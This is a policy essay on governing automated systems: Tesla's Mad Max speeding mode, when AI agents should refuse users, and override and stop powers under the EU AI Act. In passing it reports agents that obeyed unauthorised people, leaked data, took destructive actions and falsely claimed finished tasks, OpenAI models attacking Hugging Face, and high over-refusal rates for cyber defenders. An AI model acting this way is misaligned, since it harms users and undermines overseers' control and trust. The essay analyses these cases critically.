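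Carmakers already let people in the car adjust some of these priorities. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road, offers driving profiles such as Chill, Standard and Hurry. On 16 October 2025 Tesla reintroduced a more aggressive profile called Mad Max, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Tesla said it came with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, as quoted in Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

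Drivers soon reported on social media that cars in this mode broke speed limits. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* passes on a report that cars using Full Self-Driving had exceeded the limit by at least 15 mph and failed to stop at stop signs. This evidence is second-hand and does not show how often this happened.

By 24 October, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was in contact with Tesla to gather more information about its "Mad Max" mode, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). The agency said the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

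On 3 December, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla questions for that investigation about running red lights, entering opposing lanes, using the wrong lane at junctions and ignoring signals at railway crossings. It asked what warning drivers get when the car does something that may be illegal, and whether an attentive driver could intervene in time. It did not ask about speeding or the Mad Max profile. NHTSA later gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to answer its question about changes to the system.

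NHTSA's most recent step on speeding concerns Tesla's driverless taxis rather than Mad Max. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that the taxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA lists no crashes or injuries and will use the review to decide whether to grant the petition.

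People may reasonably choose how gently an automated car brakes, or whether it overtakes a lorry or stays behind it. A setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit is harder to defend, because it puts people outside the car at risk who have no say in the choice.

Selecting such a driving profile differs from overriding speed assistance, which EU law allows and which supporters of these profiles might cite. A driver who overrides a limiter can see the road she is on, and the override ends when she slows to the limit. A profile stays on until she changes it, so she may select it on a motorway and forget about it by the time the car turns into a street where children are playing.

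Whether the driver knows what speed she has chosen also matters. According to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla's manual said that drivers could set the percentage by which the car might exceed the limit to keep up with traffic. A driver who enters 10 per cent knows that the car may do 55 km/h on a 50 km/h road. In an unverified complaint to NHTSA, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025), an owner objected that version 14 of the software had removed this cap from the Standard profile and that the car often sped on highways. If the owner is right, Tesla's software sets the speed based on the driving style the driver selects, yet NHTSA still holds the driver responsible for that speed.

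A rulebook can give passengers a choice without letting them choose to speed. Censi and colleagues show that engineers can be sure of preserving the existing priorities only if they add a new rule at the bottom. A passenger's wish to hurry could go there. On a road with a limit of 90 km/h, no speed up to 90 violates the speed rule, so the car could accelerate from 80 to 90 for her if higher rules allowed it, but not to 100. A passenger who needs a hospital would require a separate emergency setting, with conditions set by lawmakers, because somebody who is merely late for work could also select a profile called Hurry.

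### Matching the speed of traffic

Defenders of faster driving styles can argue that driving at the speed limit is dangerous when everyone else is going faster. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed agreed and thought that automated cars should adapt to the prevailing speed if keeping to the limit would increase risk. The same expert thought that they should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it, so he or she was not recommending that automated cars copy other drivers in general.

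The argument for matching the speed of traffic is plausible on a busy motorway. If traffic is moving at 110 km/h where the limit is 100, a car doing 100 makes other drivers brake or change lanes. But this supports a speed of 110 at most. A car doing 120 differs from the traffic by 10 km/h, just as a car doing 100 does, and has 44 per cent more kinetic energy. The argument also doesn't support a profile that changes lanes more often to go faster, because a car using it is overtaking the traffic rather than matching it.

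Engineers can test whether matching traffic is a safety reason for speeding or an excuse. It is a safety reason only if there is enough traffic for the difference in speed to matter and no safer lawful option, such as moving to a slower lane. The car should return to the limit when traffic thins out. The passenger's hurry should make no difference, since a car that must do 110 to be safe must do so whether or not she is late. For Tesla's Mad Max mode, matching traffic looks like an excuse, because EVXL reports that Tesla promoted the mode as perfect for drivers who were running late.

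Even a genuine safety reason for exceeding the speed limit may weaken as automated cars become more common. A single car that keeps to the limit is an obstacle in fast traffic, but if a third of the cars on a motorway kept to it, many of the others would have to slow down. Cars that match the speed of the traffic around them help to keep it high. A regulator might therefore let automated cars slightly exceed the limit on motorways while they are rare and withdraw that permission later.

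None of this justifies speeding past a school. The danger to a child who steps into the road depends on the car's own speed, whether or not the car in front was going just as fast. If the allegations about Tesla's taxis are true, the company can't pass responsibility to a human driver, because its own software was driving.

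## Deciding when an AI system should refuse its user

An AI assistant's refusal is a safeguard, like a speed limiter cutting engine power. The limiter only has to compare the car's speed with a number, but the assistant has to interpret what the user wants before it can tell whether any norm applies. Suppose a landlord types "Book a locksmith to change the locks on flat 4 tomorrow" into an *AI agent*, a system that can carry out tasks such as sending emails and making bookings. This is routine maintenance if the flat is empty, but it may be an illegal eviction if a tenant who owes rent still lives there, because landlords in many countries need a court order to remove a tenant.

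An AI system should usually be more willing to explain than to act, except where the information alone could enable grave harm. For example, a landlord might ask how to change a lock. The answer would harm nobody unless he used it against a tenant, and any hardware shop could tell him. But if the system books a locksmith for him, it arranges the lock change itself.

### Five responses to a request

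The agent can respond in five ways, and it should generally go no further down this list than the case requires.

1. **Comply.** The landlord's records list flat 4 as vacant, so the agent books the locksmith.
2. **Ask about the purpose.** The records are unclear, so the agent asks whether anyone lives there.
3. **Help in part.** A tenant does live there. The agent drafts a letter about the unpaid rent and explains how to apply for a court order, but does not make the booking.
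4. **Refuse with a reason.** The landlord insists. The agent replies that it won't arrange the change of locks because the tenant is still there and he has no court order.
5. **Refer to a person.** The landlord uploads a court order, but it is unclear whether he may change the locks himself or has to wait for a bailiff. The agent suggests that he ask a housing lawyer.

Asking users about their purpose, a form of screened override, is most useful when an honest person makes an ambiguous request. A dishonest landlord can claim that a flat is empty, so the system should give an unverified answer less weight as the possible harm grows.

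An AI system should tell its user when it is refusing a request or only partly fulfilling it, and explain why. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to book a locksmith to change a tenant's locks. If the agent pretends to have made the booking, the landlord can't correct a misunderstanding or look for help elsewhere. If it gives its reason for refusing, he can point out, for example, that the tenant moved out last week.

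### Law-following AI

The obvious test for the landlord's request is whether the eviction would be legal. In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply this test more generally. They argue that in high-stakes settings, AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and refuse instructions to break it. They call the alternative an *AI henchman*, an agent that breaks the law for its user when it calculates that the benefits outweigh the risks. A henchman could appear law-abiding most of the time, because many crimes are easy to detect or not worth the risk.

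The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues covers only some laws, and gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, under which injured people can sue. They are most confident about agents that do the work of government officials, and unsure when the law should hold private users' agents to the same standard. The agent would read statutes and cases in ordinary language and could consult a lawyer about hard questions, so engineers would not have to translate each law into a formal rule.

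One argument for the proposal that AI agents should refuse illegal instructions comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee has a duty to follow her employer's instructions only if they are lawful, and she is personally liable for an unlawful act even if her employer ordered it. An AI agent without such a limit would follow unlawful instructions, and the threat of punishment could not deter it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, notes that the agency argument connects the proposal to long-established doctrine.

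Punishing users after their AI agents break the law may not be enough, because violations can be hard to detect and government officials often have immunity from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to shape how agents are designed, as it already shapes corporations. In Delaware, for example, people can form a corporation only for lawful purposes, and directors who intentionally make it break the law breach their duties.

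They also argue that the law is a more legitimate basis for refusal than a developer's own values. In early 2024, Google's Gemini refused to generate pictures of a white couple but generated pictures of couples of other races. Critics took this as evidence that the company was imposing its employees' politics on users. A law, by contrast, has usually been through a public vote, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. The argument doesn't rule out stricter refusals, but a developer that adds them should have to justify them as it would any other private limit.

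### Uncertain and conflicting laws

When lawyers disagree about what the law requires, an agent needs a way to decide which interpretation to follow. If it relied on its own, it might reach conclusions that no court would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, since an agent that expected its user to bribe the judge should not conclude that the act being judged was legal. But some questions, particularly about the powers of government, may never come before a court.

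People also take reasonable legal risks. A company may claim a tax deduction that the authorities could dispute, and its accountant would normally explain the risk and let the company decide. An AI agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be stricter than the accountant. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents perhaps should sometimes take actions that may turn out to be illegal. A warning is probably enough when the possible harm is small and falls on the user. If a mistake could seriously injure someone else, the agent should refer the question to a lawyer before acting.

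Even a correct reading of a law can cause trouble when every copy of an agent applies it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent should follow a law's literal text or its purpose. They also discuss the EU's data protection law, which regulators enforce selectively. Automated monitoring could enforce rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. The 2025 article also warns that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent. It suggests that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such cases first.

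Laws also differ between countries, and a better default than applying the stricter law everywhere is to follow the law of the place where the agent's action takes effect. Suppose a woman who lives where cannabis is legal asks an agent to have some delivered to her holiday address, in a country where it is illegal. The agent should refuse that delivery but allow one to her home. If the developer applied the stricter law everywhere, the most restrictive government would in effect make the rules for everybody. The default doesn't settle every case, since a court in one country may order a company to hand over files that another country's privacy law forbids it to release. The agent should leave that choice to the company's lawyers.

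Existing law may also be too permissive for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Many offences depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could often avoid the prohibited act whatever its mental state. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain somebody's property can't commit that kind of fraud.

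### Unjust laws and surveillance

Limiting the proposal to serious crimes does not exclude unjust laws. Virginia's ban on interracial marriage was a criminal law, and an agent that followed it would have refused to help Mildred and Richard Loving arrange their wedding. The argument from legitimacy is weaker still in a dictatorship, where criticising the ruler may be a serious crime and nobody voted for the law.

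A refusal does less damage here than a device that makes the act impossible, because the couple could have made the arrangements themselves. People will be less able to do this if they come to depend on agents for travel, payments and official forms. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and do not want law to be the only constraint on an agent.

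One remedy is to require refusal only under laws that protect people from serious harm. The agent would then refuse to help with an assault but not with a forbidden marriage. Somebody would still have to decide which laws qualify, and if developers did so, their own values would again influence what the agent refuses. Publishing the list would at least let outsiders see and challenge the choice. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow.

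The proposal could also lead to surveillance of users. To judge whether an act is legal, an agent may need to know where the user is, what he intends and who else the act affects. A record of his answers could interest the police, his employer or an insurer. The developer can reduce this risk by having the agent ask only for facts that would change its response, and by deleting those facts once nobody needs them.

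An AI system could discriminate if it guesses the facts from a user's characteristics when deciding whether to refuse a request. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crime than women. The agent might refuse a man's request but grant the same one from a woman, which could break anti-discrimination law.

### Setting an agenda before the agent acts

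The law does not settle most of an assistant's daily decisions, such as which meetings to decline. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum and his co-authors discuss a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every message, she would lose the benefit of delegating. They propose that she set a *normative agenda* before the agent starts, with rules, constraints and values, as well as conditions for handing a decision back to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

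An agenda has four kinds of content. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Content | What it specifies | Entry for the secretary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and in what order of priority | Answer routine messages and schedule meetings |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, data and recipients are in or out of bounds | Send no unpublished manuscript outside the group without the author's consent |
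| Considerations | Values and duties for cases that the rules don't settle | Confidentiality, supervision of students, the group's reputation |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand the decision to a person | An instruction conflicts with a boundary |

Suppose a collaborator has sent the leader of a research group an unpublished manuscript in confidence, and she orders her AI agent to forward it to a journalist. Forwarding it would break that confidence unless the collaborator has agreed, so the agent asks her whether he has. If so, it sends the manuscript. Otherwise, it can draft a message asking for his permission or offer the journalist an interview with her instead. If she repeats the order without his consent, the agent refuses and explains why.

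The answer would be different if the manuscript were her own and she had only planned to keep her drafts private. She could change that plan, so the agent should confirm that she wants to and then comply. In this case, however, she owes confidentiality to her collaborator and cannot release herself from that duty.

Baum and colleagues say that the agenda binds the person who sets it as well as the agent, but they also want it to be easy to revise. If the group leader could delete the confidentiality rule as soon as it got in her way, the rule would hardly bind her. Her employer could solve this by keeping control of the rules that protect other people and letting her revise the rest.

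A duty of confidentiality can have exceptions. The manuscript might show that a drug is harming patients and that its author intends to hide the harm. The agent can't establish that from one document, and sending the file to a journalist may not be the best way to protect the patients. The agent should suggest that the user take the matter to the institution's research integrity officer, who has the authority to investigate and act.

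Checking one order at a time can miss a pattern. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the agent forwards manuscripts half a dozen times, each time for a sensible reason, and spreads confidential work more widely than the group leader would accept. In another example, it declines meetings one by one because the slots are full, and most of the people it turns away are students the group leader has a duty to supervise. The agenda therefore needs triggers for totals, such as a pause after the third manuscript in a week, as well as for single actions.

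Engineers should also enforce important limits outside the language model that interprets requests. For instance, the email program could block any attachment marked confidential until a person confirms the author's consent. That limit would hold even if the model misinterpreted an order. The group leader must still explain what the agent did, a duty Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability.

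### Measuring both kinds of error

A system that interprets requests can refuse someone with a legitimate purpose or help someone who intends harm. A test has to measure both errors in the same system, because a system could avoid one of them by always refusing or always complying. A good test would use pairs of similar requests, such as one from a landlord whose flat is empty and one from a landlord whose tenant still lives there.

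Even when a system's error rates are low, most of its refusals can be mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 people ask for help in finding weaknesses in software, and 100 of them are planning an attack. The system refuses 90 per cent of the attackers and 5 per cent of the others. It therefore refuses 90 attackers and 495 legitimate users, so about 85 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. This policy still does less harm than helping everybody if an average attack does more than 5.5 times as much harm as an average wrongful refusal (495 ÷ 90).

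Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many network defenders were encountering high refusal rates across the leading AI models. This suggests that wrongful refusals are a real problem, but it doesn't show how often the same models help attackers, who have no reason to report it.

Research has documented agents complying when they should have refused. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues deliberately tried to make working agents fail and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The study shows that these failures can happen, but the list does not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

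Language models have become much better at answering legal questions. The workshop report says that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. But test questions usually supply the relevant facts, and a real user may leave them out, as when a landlord asks for help without mentioning the tenant. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and others in which language models did well on ready-made ethical cases but struggled to identify what mattered when irrelevant details were included. A test that uses only clear requests may therefore underestimate how often a system refuses when it should help, and how often it helps when it should refuse.

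### Access that depends on a role

A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by finding out who the user is before the conversation starts. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders of computer systems and a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, Daybreak Blue suits most corporate security teams and supports work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for trusted partners whose specialist work includes penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems.

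OpenAI used the same programme, Daybreak, in September for GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it considers to have critical hacking capabilities. Organisations in the programme got the model first, and ordinary subscribers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber functions limited to a small group of trusted testers, which Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) attributes to concerns about hacking.

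Under this arrangement, OpenAI makes the exception only for users whose role it has checked. Subscribers can't get the restricted functions just because they want them badly or claim to be security experts. Traffic law similarly exempts ambulances from the speed limit, but not drivers who are late for work.

Vetting helps because it reduces the share of requests that come from attackers. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 requests from approved defenders came from attackers. With the same error rates as before, the system would stop 9 of those and wrongly refuse about 500 legitimate requests. Refusing would now be justified only if an attack did at least 55 times or so as much harm as a wrongful refusal. For most defensive work, that is a good reason to relax the safeguard. An attack using the most powerful functions might do far more harm than that, so it is reasonable to limit those functions to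 a smaller group.

A user with an approved role can still make illegitimate requests. A penetration tester may attack a client's network with the client's permission, but may not attack a competitor's network. The developer should therefore grant access only for particular tasks and keep a record that lets it investigate misuse and withdraw approval.

Role-based access can also exclude people who need it. A volunteer who maintains free software may do the same work as a corporate security team but not belong to an organisation that OpenAI would approve. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The funding helps with cost, but OpenAI still decides who qualifies, so applicants need clear criteria and a way to challenge a rejection.

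Roles don't help in every emergency either. A small business owner whose server is under attack can't wait for approval. An assistant can still help the owner disconnect the server, preserve the evidence and contact a specialist without using the restricted functions.

### Refusing, preventing and reporting

After the agent refuses to book a locksmith, the landlord can still phone one himself. Cancelling a booking he had made would actively prevent him from acting, and writing to the tenant or the police would be reporting him. O'Keefe and colleagues ask agents to refuse to act illegally themselves, which does not make an agent responsible for policing its user.

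An AI system needs much stronger grounds to stop or report a user than to refuse a request, because mistakes do more harm. A landlord whose flat really is empty loses a few minutes if the agent wrongly refuses to help him, but he may face a police investigation if it wrongly reports him. Even a rare error would affect many people if the system were widely used, as with an alcohol detector in every car. Fear of being reported might also stop people, including those who most need help, from asking for advice about debts, drugs or violence at home.

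OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the episode embarrassing for OpenAI. Agents that exceed their authorised scope in this way are a reason to limit any system's discretion to act against its operator.

Silence would be indefensible in some cases, such as when a user describes a detailed plan to kill a named person. The law may also require an organisation to report certain crimes. The deployer should decide in advance which cases justify an alert and tell users about them. The system should send the alert to a trained employee, who can read the conversation in context and decide whether to contact the authorities.

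Refusing can also do harm when an agent is halfway through a task. Suppose it is paying a company's staff and has sent half the wages when it finds signs that someone has tampered with the remaining account numbers. It may pay a thief if it continues, but stopping without telling anyone may leave half the staff unable to pay their rent. The company should therefore specify before the task begins where the agent can safely pause and whom it should call.

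## Giving overseers override and stop powers under the EU AI Act

A company that uses an AI agent to pay its staff can usually decide who may interrupt the agent. The EU AI Act will limit that freedom for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint people who are able to do so.

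The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the product laws listed in Annex I of the Act and needs assessment by an outside body. An insulin pump that uses AI to calculate doses is a likely example. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as choosing whom to hire.

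### The five paragraphs of Article 14

In the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 1 of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. A hiring tool that shows a recruiter only a score and an "approve" button would probably fail this requirement, because the recruiter could not tell whether the score was sound.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on training data quality.

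**Paragraph 3** requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might build in a control that freezes it and tell employers to have a recruiter check every rejection. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says that a person often cannot or should not take part in every decision a system makes, and that the less a person can oversee, the more checking and governance the system needs.

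**Paragraph 4** lists what the overseer must be able to do. She must understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. The paragraph then requires two powers:

- Under point (d), she can decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
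- Under point (e), she can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The override power concerns one output, whereas the stop power concerns the system's operation. The table gives invented examples for two products.

| System | Overriding an output | Stopping the system | A possible safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
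| Hiring tool | A recruiter puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist | She stops the tool from processing applications | Applications wait in the queue and no rejection letters go out |
| Insulin pump on a hospital ward | A doctor rejects a dose that the pump has calculated | She ends automatic dosing | The pump delivers a fixed rate that she has set, and a nurse gets an alert |

An overseer who can only override outputs, or only stop the system, will sometimes lack the power she needs. Suppose a software fault makes the hiring tool reject everyone who attended a certain university. A recruiter who could only override outputs would have to find the affected applicants one by one while the tool rejected more. If the tool had instead misread a single CV, stopping it would needlessly delay hundreds of other applicants. Timing matters too, since a recruiter can reverse a rejection the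 next day but a doctor can't take back insulin that the pump has delivered.

### A power with a purpose

Providers must enable overseers to do all this "as appropriate and proportionate", which lets providers match the controls to the product. A program that marks one exam paper at a time may not need an elaborate stop button, because the examiner can stop submitting papers. But a provider that leaves out a control should be able to explain why the risk does not require it.

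An employer can probably ask a recruiter to give a reason when she overrides the tool, because paragraph 4 does not require overrides to be effortless. Requiring a manager's permission for every override would be harder to reconcile with the Act, because the person assigned to oversee the tool could no longer decide for herself whether to override it.

The people a deployer assigns to oversee the system have these powers so that they can reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 doesn't give users a general right to make the system do what they want. For example, a manager can't rely on it to move a friend up the shortlist, and a user can't rely on it to make an AI assistant carry out a request the assistant has refused. The Act's rules for deployers also don't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article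 2*.

### Competence, training and authority

A provider can supply a stop button, but the deployer decides who may press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A recruiter lacks the competence to correct her hiring tool if she doesn't know that it misjudges career breaks, and she lacks the authority if she knows this but has to follow the tool's ranking anyway.

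The duty in Article 26 resembles the tracing condition of meaningful human control, but it also concerns what the organisation lets the overseer do.

Stopping a system can be a duty as well as a power. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The overseer will often be the first to notice such a risk, so she needs to know whom to tell after stopping the system. Otherwise a colleague on the next shift may turn it back on.

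### The two-person check

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

In a hypothetical case, if a system produced 1,000 false matches and each checker, working alone, wrongly confirmed one in ten, one checker would let 100 through and two would let 10 through. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the same blurred image can mislead both people. It could almost disappear if the second checker saw the first one's answer and just agreed, so the word "separately" is important.

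The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators might take that view if the delay could let a dangerous suspect escape. But a false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so a second check is also more valuable there. The rest of Article 14 still applies. When police use a system to identify people from earlier recordings, Article 26 also bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

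### When the rules apply

As of October 2026, neither article applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The omnibus's amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of either article.

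The Act also exempts older systems. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting Article 14, until it significantly changes the design. Private employers could therefore use such a tool for years without the override that the Act requires in newer ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

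### Why cars and machines are not directly covered

Many cars have AI systems that brake or steer, but Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Annex I divides product laws into two sections. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Section B includes the laws on vehicle *type approval*, the process by which authorities approve a model before its maker can sell it. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, and these do not include Article 14 or Article 26.

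The Act can still influence these products through their own laws. The European Union requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules in areas such as aviation and vehicles, so Article 14 may shape future type-approval rules. For now, a driver's power to override speed assistance comes from the 2019 vehicle safety regulation, not the AI Act.

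The exemption covers only systems that are high-risk because they belong to such a product. If a haulage firm uses AI to choose which drivers to hire, that system comes under Annex III like any other hiring tool.

The 2026 amendments also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, but need not reflect Article 26. A machine may therefore come with a well-designed stop control while the duty to appoint a trained overseer depends on other law, such as workplace safety rules. Lifts, toys and medical devices stay under the Act, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

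### An overseer who discriminates

Suppose a manufacturer uses a high-risk AI system to rank applicants for an accounting job. The system recommends the best-qualified applicant, a woman, on lawful grounds. The recruiter who oversees the system thinks people from her country are unreliable, so he moves her below a less qualified man.

The override control met Article 14's requirement because it let the recruiter reverse the recommendation. But the Act does not make every reversal lawful. Oversight is supposed to protect fundamental rights, and he used it to violate one. Discrimination law applies to his decision as it would if he had not used the software.

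The company could not solve this problem by removing the override, because that would also stop an honest colleague from correcting a tool that discriminates. The software can't distinguish the two recruiters, since it can record that a recruiter changed the ranking but not his real motive.

A screened override would help more. The company could require a job-related reason before a change takes effect, and ask a second recruiter to compare the two applications without seeing names or nationalities. A prejudiced recruiter may still invent a plausible reason, such as "better fit for the team", so the company should also look for patterns in the overrides. If he reverses 20 of 100 recommendations in favour of foreign applicants but only 5 of 100 in favour of nationals, the difference is a reason to read the files, though it doesn't prove discrimination, because the tool might overrate foreign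 qualifications.

Such a check may require data on applicants' ethnic origin, which employers normally have to handle with great care. The amended Act lets deployers of high-risk systems process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they meet conditions on security and deletion. The recitals mention bias caused by deployers' own actions, so this permission probably covers a check on overrides.

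Records are another weak point. Deployers must keep any system-generated logs they control for at least six months. But if the recruiter leaves the ranking unchanged and phones the man to offer him the job, the logs may not show the override. The employer should store each final decision beside the recommendation, and may need to keep these records for longer than six months because discrimination disputes can last longer. The applicant is unlikely to discover what happened. The employer must tell her that it used a high-risk system, but Article 26 does not require it to say that the system recommended her and a person overruled it.

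### A machine that is dangerous to stop

An automated scrapyard crane is carrying two tonnes of steel with an electromagnet when the overseer sees a worker walk underneath. If her stop button cut all the power, the magnet would drop the steel.

To prevent this kind of accident, the European Union's machinery regulation requires that loads on lifting machines not fall freely and unexpectedly, even if the power fails or the operator stops the machine. It allows some circuits to stay connected to their energy source to hold parts. Magnetic and vacuum lifting pads may not fully meet the rule on holding a load, so the regulation requires their instructions to explain the limits of use. The yard might therefore have to keep everyone out of the area under the crane.

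The crane's stop control should halt its movement but keep the magnet on, with a battery in case the mains supply fails. It should also brake gradually where there is room, because a hanging load swings when the crane stops suddenly. Stopping leaves the steel above the worker, so the overseer needs a second command that moves the load to a clear area and lowers it once the worker is out of the way. She also has to know which command to use first.

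The same problem affects machines that carry people. The carrier must not stop so sharply that it hurts the occupants, and its doors must stay closed if it halts between landings where somebody could fall out.

The insulin pump is an even harder case, and Article 14 will apply to it directly as a medical device. In AESIA's example, a physical fault gives the pump false readings, so it proposes the wrong dose. A doctor who suspects this can reject the dose. She may also want to end automatic dosing, but a patient with type 1 diabetes needs a continuous supply of insulin and could become dangerously ill within hours if the pump stopped and nobody noticed. Switching to a fixed background rate is then safer than stopping the pump. But if the patient's blood sugar is already very low, the pump should stop delivering insulin for a while.

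The provider therefore has to work out which state is safe at each stage of the system's operation, how long the system takes to reach it and who must act afterwards. Article 14 allows for this because it requires the system to halt in a safe state but doesn't require it to halt immediately.

### Whether overseers correct errors

Supporters of human oversight expect it to improve decisions. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies several such claims in the literature, including that oversight can reduce bias and error and that it makes people accountable for what AI systems do. Experiments can test the claim about bias.

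Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with volunteers from the experiment, experts on fair AI and policymakers.

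The professionals were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the biased system from discriminating. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. The research centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

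The researchers' accounts differ on how much attention participants paid to the AI. A conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reports that overseers followed its advice in 55 per cent of cases, whereas the EU Policy Lab (2024) had written that they "largely ignored" it, in line with their discriminatory preferences. Both could be true, because a decision can match the AI's advice without being influenced by it. Someone who chose between two applicants by tossing a coin would agree with the AI half the time.

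The study is strong evidence against assuming that professionals will notice and correct biased recommendations. It also suggests that choosing a fairer system can do more good than adding a person to oversee an unfair one. It does not test whether people can stop a system that is obviously malfunctioning, which is probably easier.

Overseers can also make a good system worse. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An overseer reverses 40 of those, but also reverses 5 per cent of the 900 that were right, which adds 45 errors and raises the total from 100 to 105. If a better system makes 20 errors and she reverses the same shares of wrong and right recommendations, she corrects 8 and adds 49, so the total rises from 20 to 61. Some errors are much worse than others, so the count alone isn't enough to decide whether she should stay. But a deployer that records only the errors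 she catches will think she is helping in both cases.

### Green's criticism and a reply

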